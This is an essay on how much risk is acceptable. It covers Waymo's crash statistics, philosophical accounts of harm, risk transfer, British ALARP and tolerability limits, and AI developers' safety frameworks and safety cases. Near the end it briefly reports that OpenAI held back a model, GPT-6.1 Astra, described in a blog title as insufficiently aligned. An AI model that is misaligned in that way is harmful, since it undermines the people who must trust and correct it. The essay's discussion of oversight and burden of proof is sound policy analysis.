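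The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, which is the objection that matters most for the British standard. Teoh and colleagues accept the benchmark as a fair account of how people drive, but they say that beating it does not by itself make a fleet "safe". For a stricter comparison, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's injury claims over 25 million miles with those for all human-driven cars and for recent models only, which have better safety equipment and fewer claims. Waymo's rate of injury claims was 92% lower than the rate for all cars and 90% lower than the rate for recent models. This makes it less likely that Waymo looks good only because other people drive old cars, but it doesn't isolate careful drivers.

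### What the data can't yet show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This is higher than RAND's 1.09 partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each driver.) At that rate, average drivers would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none, so Waymo's record is only limited evidence that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile.

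Average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do better, Waymo would need them to have been in no more than one. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. But it reports three crashes with "serious injury or worse", a category that includes fatal crashes, so at most three were fatal, leaving aside crashes for which it could not get a police report. If all three were fatal, average drivers would have been in three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. The figures suggest fewer deaths but don't establish it, and six may be too high an estimate because Waymo's cars spend so much time on slow streets.

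One crash can shift numbers this small. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count that ignores fault would include such a death, although the other car hit him first.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, criticised Waymo for suggesting that it was already saving lives when it was providing about 50,000 rides a week. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, he estimated that at that pace Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo has since grown so fast that the 20-year estimate no longer applies, but it still needs to drive more miles to support a claim about deaths.

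Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Simulation can provide such results long before a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles. But the results depend on the simulation's accuracy, and they leave out any new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

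### How much safer people want the cars to be

Many people would not be satisfied with a car that was only slightly safer than a human driver. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

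Surveys suggest that people would accept automated cars that are less than perfectly safe. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, and compared the answers for automated and human-driven cars. Respondents would tolerate automated cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half hoped for a risk about one-hundredth of the present level.

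Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) attribute such demands to two biases. People distrust algorithms more than they distrust other people, and most drivers believe they are better than average. The researchers found neither bias easy to overcome in their experiments, and warn that both could delay a technology that saves lives.

But a driver who claims to be safer than average may well be right. A few dangerous drivers push the average crash rate up, so most people can be safer than average. In the hypothetical case with 10 crashes per million miles, every sober, attentive driver has a crash rate a third below the average. An automated car would have to be 1.5 times as safe as the average driver just to avoid making those people worse off.

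Doubt about the evidence justifies a further margin. If a company's estimate of its crash rate could be wrong by a factor of two, a car it calls twice as safe might be no safer. An attentive driver who allows for that error would reasonably ask for a car three times as safe as the average. That is fairly close to the four to five times that Liu's respondents wanted, and far below a hundred times. A cautious person could add something for the chance that a single faulty software update affects every car at once.

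Some people object to experimenting on the public without permission, and a lower crash rate does not answer that objection, however large the improvement. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier relays the argument that a drug company can't escape the rules for trials by pointing out that patients would die of cancer anyway. He finds both that argument and the opposing one compelling.

If people demand a safety margin because the evidence is uncertain, the margin should shrink as the evidence improves, but it probably won't if it comes from bias. Waymo estimates that its cars have 5.6 times fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers, and the figure calculated from IIHS rates is 5.3. If Liu's respondents applied their lower demand to injuries, Waymo would already meet it. Someone who wanted automated cars to be five times as safe in 2019 because the data were poor now has a reason to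 accept these cars, at least on injuries. Someone who now asks for fifty times as safe has to explain why the extra safety is worth waiting for, since people remain exposed to the risk from current drivers in the meantime.

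## When the harm falls on different people

A fleet of automated cars can crash less often than human drivers and still kill someone no human driver would have hit. Likewise, in the opening example, the five people the protective measure kills need not be among the 100 who would have died without it.

Suppose floods drown 100 people a year in a town of 100,000, and a channel would divert the water past a village of 10,000 that has never flooded. With the channel, 25 townspeople and five villagers would drown each year. The yearly risk in the town would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 4,000, but the risk in the village would rise from zero to one in 2,000, twice the town's new risk. If the channel ran through the town instead and drowned five more townspeople, the total would still be 30 deaths a year, but every resident's risk would have fallen.

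### What it means to harm someone

On the *counterfactual account* of harm, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off, on the whole, than they would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015) defends this account in *Harm* and specifies that the comparison is with the closest possible world in which the event doesn't happen. In effect, this applies the comparative standard to one person at a time. The channel harms a villager who drowns in it, however many townspeople it saves, but not a townsman who drowns in it during a flood that would have drowned him anyway.

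The counterfactual account runs into trouble when a second cause would have produced the same harm. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment and that either bullet alone would have killed him. If either person had not fired, Parfit would still have died, so neither left him worse off. The account therefore implies that neither harmed him, even though they shot him dead.

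Parfit keeps the account and adds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To decide whose acts belong to that set, he looks for the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here that group is X and Y. Parfit would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire one of the killers.

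In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks him into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves someone else's life in a way that unavoidably kills Parfit at once, without pain. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly. X alone makes up the smallest group, because Y would not have killed Parfit if X had not poisoned him. A safety measure resembles Y's act if it saves some people and, in doing so, kills only people whom the danger was about to kill. But its makers would have to know that it would kill no one else, and they rarely do.

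The other standard difficulty concerns failures to benefit. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) gives the example of Batman not giving Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than if he had received them, so the account implies that Batman has harmed him, which seems absurd. By the same reasoning, a company would harm every driver it didn't give a free air bag.

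*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes to answer such objections by treating only some alternatives as relevant. Someone then has to say which ones are relevant, much as someone making a safety claim has to defend a baseline.

### Killing a few to save many

Warren Quinn argues that doing harm requires stronger reasons than allowing it. If he is right, the five villagers count more heavily against the channel than five of the townspeople it fails to save. Consequentialists reply that the 75 townspeople the channel saves each year have as much to lose as the villagers. In their view, refusing to dig the channel is also a decision, and a government that lets 75 people die by refusing puts its own innocence ahead of their lives.

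*Self Defense and Rights* (1976), a philosophy lecture, describes a case that weighs against simply counting lives. A man has attacked somebody and now lies helpless. His victim could save five other people by cutting him up and giving them his parts. That would save four lives on balance, yet the victim surely may not do it, and the lecture suggests this is because of the attacker's right to life. The channel is easier to defend because nobody uses the villagers to save the town, since the townspeople would be just as safe if every villager got out of the water in time.

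The two positions can lead to different designs. Suppose engineers could fence the channel so that no villager drowned, but the fenced channel would carry less water and 40 townspeople would die each year. A consequentialist would leave the fence out, because 30 deaths are fewer than 40. Someone who counts each death the channel causes as *w* times as bad as a death it fails to prevent would compare 25 + 5*w* with 40, and would want the fence if *w* were more than 3. They would prefer no channel at all only if 25 + 5*w* were more than 100, which requires *w* to be more than 15. Many who believe in rights would refuse to set any such number, but the calculation shows how strongly someone must object to killing before they would reject a measure like this.

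Programmers of automated cars have to answer this question. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, suggest that a car that can no longer avoid hurting someone may try to reduce the harm, but may not steer into anyone who was not already in danger. It could not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They accept that this probably won't minimise deaths, but defend the simple rule as workable until people agree on something better.

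Their rule follows the 2017 German ethics commission, which held that a car should not sacrifice people who get no direct benefit from automation. But the commission also allowed that reducing the number of innocent victims might sometimes be justified.

### Consent and compensation

Consent can affect whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save others. Futility Closet's *A Good Deed* (2011) reprints part of a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot a row of captives. If Jim kills one captive himself, the others will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier will kill them all. The captives beg him to accept. Each is certain to die if he refuses and has a good chance of living if he agrees, so none of them can easily complain that he traded their life for somebody else's.

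If the channel ran through the town, the townspeople would be in a similar position, since each of them would face less risk. The villagers have no such reason to agree. A vote among all 110,000 people would probably favour the channel, but the townspeople cannot consent for the villagers. Similarly, a robotaxi passenger accepts some risk by getting in, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car has not.

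Compensation works best for losses that money can replace. If the channel floods a villager's barn and the town pays for a better one, the villager is no worse off overall, and on the counterfactual account nobody has harmed him. No payment can do this for someone who has drowned. The town could instead pay every villager in advance for bearing a risk of one in 2,000, or offer to move them. If each villager were free to refuse and took the money, they would also have consented to the risk. A town that gains enough to compensate the villagers but keeps the money has done nothing for them.

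The amount of compensation also matters. Koopman and Widen cite a European Commission ethics report that calls for a fair and effective way to compensate people injured by automated vehicles. But they also raise the concern that residents of disadvantaged areas would probably receive less than other people for the same harm. A company that tests prototypes there would then pay less for its mistakes, which would give it a reason to put the risk on the poor.

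### How a safer average can hide greater risk

Koopman and Widen's main complaint is that the car industry judges safety by the total number of deaths or injuries. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine that automated driving halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. With invented figures, that could look like this:

| | Deaths before | Deaths after |
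|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 200 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

The total of 500 lives saved leaves out that walking has become twice as deadly and that nearly all the benefit has gone to people in vehicles. Koopman and Widen call such a shift *risk transfer*. They expect the public to reject it, especially if the new victims are children, road workers, disabled people or others who are easily hurt. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a more extreme example in which yearly US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone who dies is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light.

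An average can also hide which part of a car makes it safer. Suppose a new model has 10% fewer fatal crashes only because it brakes automatically in emergencies, and its computer driver is worse than a person driving the same car would be. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*, because the automatic braking makes up for the computer's mistakes. They cite Noah Goodall, who found that, after adjustment, early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off. The same vehicles still looked very safe compared with the average American car.

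Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, but they add five further tests:

- The cars should shift as little risk as possible from one group to another, and none on balance onto vulnerable or disadvantaged people.
- They should almost never drive in a way that would count as negligent in a human, and should be good at avoiding other people's mistakes.
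- Their makers should follow the industry's own safety standards.
- Each separate behaviour, such as how the car treats stop signs, should be free of unreasonable risk.
- Companies should be open about accidents, accept responsibility for them and deal with other questions of fairness.

A self-driving car has to pass every test, so saving many passengers can't make up for running red lights. Courts already treat people this way, and someone who has saved a thousand lives can still be convicted of homicide.

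The case against relying on totals is stronger than the evidence that automated cars shift risk onto pedestrians. Koopman and Widen's most striking examples are hypothetical, and in Waymo's own figures, injury crashes with pedestrians have fallen more than injury crashes overall. Koopman and Widen also report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. But the Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, so more incidents would be likely there even if the cars behaved no worse than elsewhere.

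Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If researchers check 20 groups whose risk has not changed, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. They therefore need to choose the groups in advance and wait for enough data on each.

A ban on making any group worse off would also protect people whose current safety endangers others. If carmakers replaced heavy cars with lighter ones, fewer pedestrians but slightly more drivers might die. Koopman and Widen's rule could allow this because it is strictest about shifting risk onto vulnerable people. They acknowledge that limiting risk transfer may mean the technology saves fewer lives.

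### "If I do not, someone else will"

People who contribute to a harm often say it would happen without them, as AI developers do when they point to a less careful rival. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought anyone who judges acts mainly by the difference they make would find the excuse very hard to refute.

A related excuse is that one person's share is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 villagers who each have 100 beans for lunch. In one raid, 100 bandits each eat one villager's lunch. A week later, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and in the passage that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", even though the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

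Glover's answer is to count each small harm as a fraction instead of rounding it down to zero. Pomona College's lecture notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), call this his Principle of Divisibility. Each bandit takes a hundredth of a lunch from each of 100 people, which adds up to one whole lunch, the same amount he took the first time.

In other cases, most acts do nothing and one act triggers the harm. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (Pomona College, 2021) gives Glover's example of using an electric heater during a power shortage, when too many heaters cause a shutdown. If a shutdown would leave 10,000 homes cold, and each extra heater has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing it, then each heater's expected harm is one cold home. Parfit warns against ignoring small chances like this. He points out that if nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk, there would fairly soon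 be a catastrophe, because there are many reactors with many parts in each.

Parfit's version of the bean example is more disturbing. In the Bad Old Days, each of 1,000 torturers had one victim and turned the switch on that victim's machine 1,000 times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together the turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the 1,000 machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

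Parfit concludes that pain can grow by amounts too small for the sufferer to notice. The 1,000 turns together plainly made the pain worse, which could not have happened if no single turn made it any worse. Some people hold instead that pain cannot get worse unless the sufferer can notice the change. They have to accept that a series of steps can make things worse overall even though none of the steps does.

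Parfit considered two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. Either each one adds a tiny amount of pain to 1,000 people, which adds up to a great deal, or each belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. In 1984 he relied on the second because fewer people would dispute it. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he changed his mind and argued that the effects of single acts are enough to explain the wrong. He imagines a torturer's nephew who tries the button on a day when the machines are already half charged. The victims suffer the same whether other torturers or lightning charged the machines, so Parfit thinks we should judge the nephew the same way in both cases.

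The same draft replaces the torturers with drivers in a city like Los Angeles who don't repair their exhaust filters. No single driver makes the air noticeably worse, but many people suffer. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the question for the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which reportedly affected large numbers of people slightly and imperceptibly. If a leak adds a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of ten million people, the expected harm is ten deaths, although each person has little reason to worry.

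### When the excuse holds

Sometimes another person's contribution makes no difference. Parfit describes helpers who pour water into a cart for wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives every man a few extra drops, so each helper should add one. But once the cart is full, another pint only makes it overflow, so a latecomer has no reason to pour.

If someone else will do a job, that can also be a good reason to be more useful elsewhere. In another case, four people must stand on a platform to lift 100 trapped miners to safety. Parfit could be one of the four, or he could save ten other people by himself. A fifth person is ready to take his place, so he should go. If nobody could replace him, he should stay, even if he could save 50 people elsewhere.

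Harmful acts are harder to excuse. Suppose a river dies if at least four factories discharge waste into it, and five do. Each factory can say that stopping alone would not save the river, but any two could save it by stopping together. There are ten such pairs, so no single pair is the smallest group Parfit looks for. Still, every factory belongs to four of the pairs, which is enough reason to ask each what it has done to find a partner. Parfit holds that someone who could have persuaded a group to do better ought to have done so.

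Parfit's later draft adds that each should stop if they lose nothing by it and there is the slightest chance that enough others will stop too, because stopping can't do harm and may help. The excuse is sound when there is no such chance and stopping has a real cost, since a factory would then pay for a filter that prevented no harm. It fails if the five agreed beforehand to go on polluting, because each promise made the others more likely to pollute. Likewise, a company that encourages its rivals to be careless can't then claim that their carelessness was beyond its control.

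### Checking who bears the harm

Anyone judging a claim of overall improvement can start by breaking the result down by group, including at least the people who benefit, bystanders and the people most easily hurt. For the flood channel, this means separate figures for the town and the village. It also means asking whether the villagers agreed and what they received.

New victims need a separate count, because lives saved elsewhere can cancel them out in the total. Often nobody can identify them, but if deaths in a group rise, the increase is the minimum number of new victims. If 200 pedestrians would have died without automated cars and 400 die with them, at least 200 of the dead would otherwise have lived. The true number may be higher, because the cars may also have saved some of the original 200 and killed others instead. If deaths in a group fall, there may still be new victims, so investigators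 have to look at how people died. For example, if someone drowns in a flood channel on a day when the town it protects would not have flooded, that is a new death even if fewer people died that year.

When a speaker says that the harm would have happened anyway, the test is whether there would be less harm if everyone who could say the same held back. If so, the speaker's act is one of a set of acts that together cause the harm. The excuse may still hold, but the speaker has to show that the others would certainly have gone ahead, that their own act added nothing to the damage, and that there was no realistic way to get the others to stop.

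## Setting a limit on total risk

A measure can improve on every alternative and still leave people in great danger. In the opening example, the measure cuts deaths from 100 a year to 30, but the authorities had agreed to tolerate only 20. A limit alone isn't enough either, because once deaths are down to 19, a limit of 20 gives nobody a reason to save any of those 19 people, even if doing so would cost almost nothing. British safety regulators therefore use both a limit and a comparison.

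### What is reasonably practicable

The comparison comes from a court case described in the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of notes on safety law. A miner called Edwards was walking along an underground roadway when part of it collapsed and killed him. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which replied that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive.

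The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of mine roadways secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to do better, according to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). In the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith explained this test by imagining a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble of averting it on the other. The owner was excused only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

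The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, still relies on that judgment. It expects employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A measure that costs £2 million and provides safety benefits worth £1 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the Edwards test, the employer may have to pay for it anyway, because a cost of twice the benefit is not necessarily grossly disproportionate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

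HSE ignores the size and finances of a business when it judges what is reasonable, so an employer can't use lack of money as an excuse. If several options are reasonable by this test, the employer must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and nearly as safe.

This makes ALARP more demanding than the comparative standard. The measure that leaves 30 people dead meets the comparative standard because it is better than doing nothing. An inspector applying ALARP would ask why the authorities had not chosen the rival measure, which leaves 25 dead, and would not accept an improvement on doing nothing as a sufficient reason.

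### Working out a gross disproportion

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the case of a chemical plant that could explode. The chance is one in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance of an explosion during its lifetime is about one in 4,000. The benefit of eliminating that danger is the value of the casualties prevented, multiplied by the chance that they would have happened:

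| Casualties if the plant explodes | Value of preventing one (2003) | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| 40 permanent injuries | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| 100 serious injuries | £20,500 | £512 |
| 200 slight injuries | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

The company then multiplies the total by a *disproportion factor*, the ratio of costs to benefits above which the costs count as grossly disproportionate. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The amount is low for an accident that could kill 20 people because the accident will probably never happen.

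There is no formula for the factor. HSE says its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they start from 2 if the risk is low and 10 if it is high. If the authorities in the opening example used a factor of 3 and HSE's current value of £2.26 million per life, the rival measure's five extra lives would be worth £34 million a year. They would have to choose the rival unless it cost over £34 million a year more than their own measure.

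The result depends on estimates, and HSE warns that some of them can be wrong by a factor of three or more. Suppose a safety system for the chemical plant costs £150,000. The company could reject it because the price is above the £93,000 ceiling. But if explosions are three times as likely as the company thinks, the ceiling rises to nearly £280,000 and the system is worth buying. HSE would therefore not find the refusal compelling unless the company had already used a pessimistic estimate.

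### The three bands

A cost-benefit test has no upper limit. If a factory were profitable enough and its dangers expensive enough to remove, the test could approve almost any risk to the workers. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which dates from 2001, adds a limit by dividing risks into three bands:

| Band | A person's yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
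| Tolerable | Between that limit and 1 in a million | Continue only if the risk is ALARP, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though cheap improvements are still a duty |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. It applies to people on whom somebody else imposes a risk "in the wider interest of society", such as the villagers beside the flood channel. The channel gave each villager a yearly risk of one in 2,000, five times the limit, so anyone who applied HSE's figures would reject it no matter how many townspeople it saved.

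At the bottom of the scale, HSE compares an annual risk of death of one in a million with the average risk of dying from any cause, which is about one in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year, but it saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. Trying to eliminate that risk could easily cause more deaths than it prevented.

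HSE considered simpler schemes. A limit by itself can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. The three bands combine a fixed limit at the top with a weighing of costs below it. HSE expects employers in every band to follow established good practice.

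HSE says that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, against a limit of one in 1,000, and even in mining and quarrying the rate was about one in 14,600. Most of the pressure on employers comes from ALARP and good practice, which an industry would miss if it copied only the limit.

HSE has a separate limit for disasters. At a major industrial site, it considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the chance is greater than one in 5,000 a year. If a site were exactly at that limit and each accident killed exactly 50 people, it would cause an average of one death per century. Regulators would give little attention to a site that killed one person every hundred years. HSE treats the disaster differently because people object more to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

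### Objections to the numbers

The limits are conventions; nobody discovered that a risk stops being tolerable just above one in 1,000. The disaster limit goes back to the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk "just tolerable" after some improvements. HSE has never claimed that one set of figures suits every industry, though companies can forget this. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises both the targets and how they are used.

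A limit can be a convention and still make people safer, as speed limits do. A public limit is chosen before a particular dispute begins, so a company can't change it when its own plant turns out to exceed it. In June 2025, HSE said that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind the three bands.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* values a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of that is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is for lost output, insurance and similar costs. Many people find it offensive to put a price on a life, and the figure does not entitle an employer to cause a death by paying that amount. It is easier to defend when it is spread over many people. If a guard rail removes a one-in-100,000 risk of death from each of 100,000 workers, it saves one life on average, and the figure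 justifies spending about £23 per worker before anybody applies a disproportion factor.

An employer who turns down a £5 million guard that would save one life has valued that life at less than £5 million, even without naming a price. The British system also limits the harm that pricing lives can do, because HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a justification for an intolerable risk. It is still fair to object that the employer keeps the money saved while the worker bears the risk, and a disproportion factor reduces this unfairness without removing it.

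The most serious worry is that people will bend their estimates to fit the limit. An engineer whose plant must have a risk below one in 10,000 can usually find assumptions that put it at one in 12,000. HSE guards against this by demanding cautious assumptions, testing how the answer changes when they are varied, and forbidding companies to use a calculation to excuse ignoring good practice. These safeguards work best in old industries, where inspectors have seen hundreds of similar plants and know the accident record, and are much weaker for a technology whose worst accidents have never happened.

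### Why AI companies set limits on capabilities instead

AI companies' safety frameworks are meant to keep risk "at an acceptable level", according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The frameworks seldom give a number for the acceptable level of risk.

One proposal is to borrow the method of aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe how this would work:

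1. The company states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It might say, for instance, that the yearly chance of its model causing an attack that kills 1,000 people must stay below one in 10,000.
2. It chooses something it can measure as a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of laboratory skills.
3. It sets a standard for its safeguards that applies once the model reaches a certain score.
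4. It shows, by modelling how an attack could happen, that safeguards of that standard keep the risk below the stated limit.
5. If it can't meet the standard, it pauses.

Most companies start at the second step. They define a *capability threshold*, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. This is reasonable because testers can check now whether a model gives useful answers about a virus, but nobody can measure the yearly probability of an attack that has never occurred.

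The drawback appears when someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". Suppose such a model without safeguards would create a 1% yearly chance of an attack, and the safeguards stop 95% of attempts. The chance falls to one in 2,000. If the limit were one in 10,000, the safeguards would have to stop 99%. Without a limit, the company decides whether 95% is sufficient.

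Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

SaferAI took the criteria for those scores from a method that one of its own researchers had helped to write. The scores reflect what companies had put in their documents, which may be better or worse than what they do, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy. The pattern across the industry is more informative than the ranking. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could improve their governance by copying one another, but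 there is little good practice to copy on limits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may still have to be developed.

That is a reason to develop them, not to leave the limit out. A company that states no limit still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it will accept, but outsiders can't see that limit or notice when it rises.

The law has begun to rely on these documents. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets criteria for managing risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. It will be very hard to show that a company has broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable" if only the company knows what it meant by the word.

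### Who has to prove what

Suppose the limit on the risk of a catastrophe is one in 10,000 a year, and the best available evidence can't distinguish a risk of one in a million from a risk of one in 100. The developer can't release its model if it has to prove that the risk is within the limit, but it can if critics have to prove that the risk is over the limit. With a new technology, the burden of proof can therefore matter more than the limit.

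The burden of proof fell on the mine owner in Edwards, but Justice Stevens put it on the regulator in the American benzene case. A *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, follows the British approach because the developer has to make the case, and silence or missing data count against the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Where British law requires a safety case, HSE can reject it and stop the work.

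According to Stelling and colleagues, the developer of an AI model usually argues that the model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Inability is the easiest to test, but that argument fails once the model becomes capable enough, and the developer then has to rely on the other two.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that companies have not accepted the burden of proof. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning about superintelligence, published their essay in a series whose contributors speak only for themselves. The essay reviews five frameworks, all from March 2025 or earlier, and finds that none states how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions or includes a plan to estimate that risk.

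They argue that a company that lists the dangers it has thought of, guards against those and goes ahead is treating every other danger as small enough to ignore. That is a confident claim, and the frameworks offer no evidence for it. For example, Anthropic's policy at the time required a compelling case that the company had overlooked no threat carrying substantial risk. But Anthropic also wrote in that policy that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments.

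Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the chance that they fail to foresee a dangerous capability, fail to detect it, or fail to guard against it. Suppose a model has such a capability and each failure has a 5% chance, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A company that considered only how well its safeguards work would estimate the chance at 5%.

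A company can object that the 5% for failing to foresee something would be a guess, and that a guess printed in a safety document looks like knowledge. Collman and colleagues reply that the purpose of publishing a guess is to let others attack it. They point to NASA, which publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. But NASA can draw on tests of valves and engines, and no comparable tests exist for dangers that nobody has imagined. An honest estimate for AI might run from 0.01% to 10%, a range too wide to show that a model was within any sensible limit. That result is still useful if the developer carries the burden of proof, because it means the developer has not made its case.

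The essay is less convincing as evidence of how large the risk is. It says that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone creates superintelligence at the present level of understanding, and that this conclusion doesn't need a formal assessment. The missing numbers show that companies have not demonstrated safety, but not that the risk is high.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards accepting the burden. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said this documentation should *ideally* amount to a safety case, but it called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.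 Its position is therefore more cautious than the call for mandatory safety cases that people sometimes report. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi did not know whether the plan would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would put the industry far ahead of its present practice.

The timing of a safety case and the choice of who judges it matter as much as the wording. Most safety promises concern release, but a model can do damage while its developer is still training it, and a case made just before release comes too late to address that danger. In November OpenAI said that its decisions at each stage may go to its own Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. Internal review can have an effect, and OpenAI did hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company that stands to profit from a release is still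 judging its own safety case, which the Coal Board was not allowed to do.

### When the limit and the comparison disagree

Two hypothetical products show how a limit and a comparison can conflict. A town limits deaths from street vehicles to 100 per million residents a year, and sets the same limit for deaths from stove fumes. It also has a marginal test that bars any new product from adding more than 10 deaths per million. One company wants to introduce delivery robots, and another wants to replace the town's old stoves with a cleaner model.

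| | Delivery robots | New stove |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per million a year without it | 95 | 300 |
| Deaths per million a year with it | 103 | 150 |
| Marginal test (adds at most 10) | Passes | Passes |
| Comparative standard (fewer deaths) | Fails | Passes |
| Risk limit (at most 100) | Fails | Fails |

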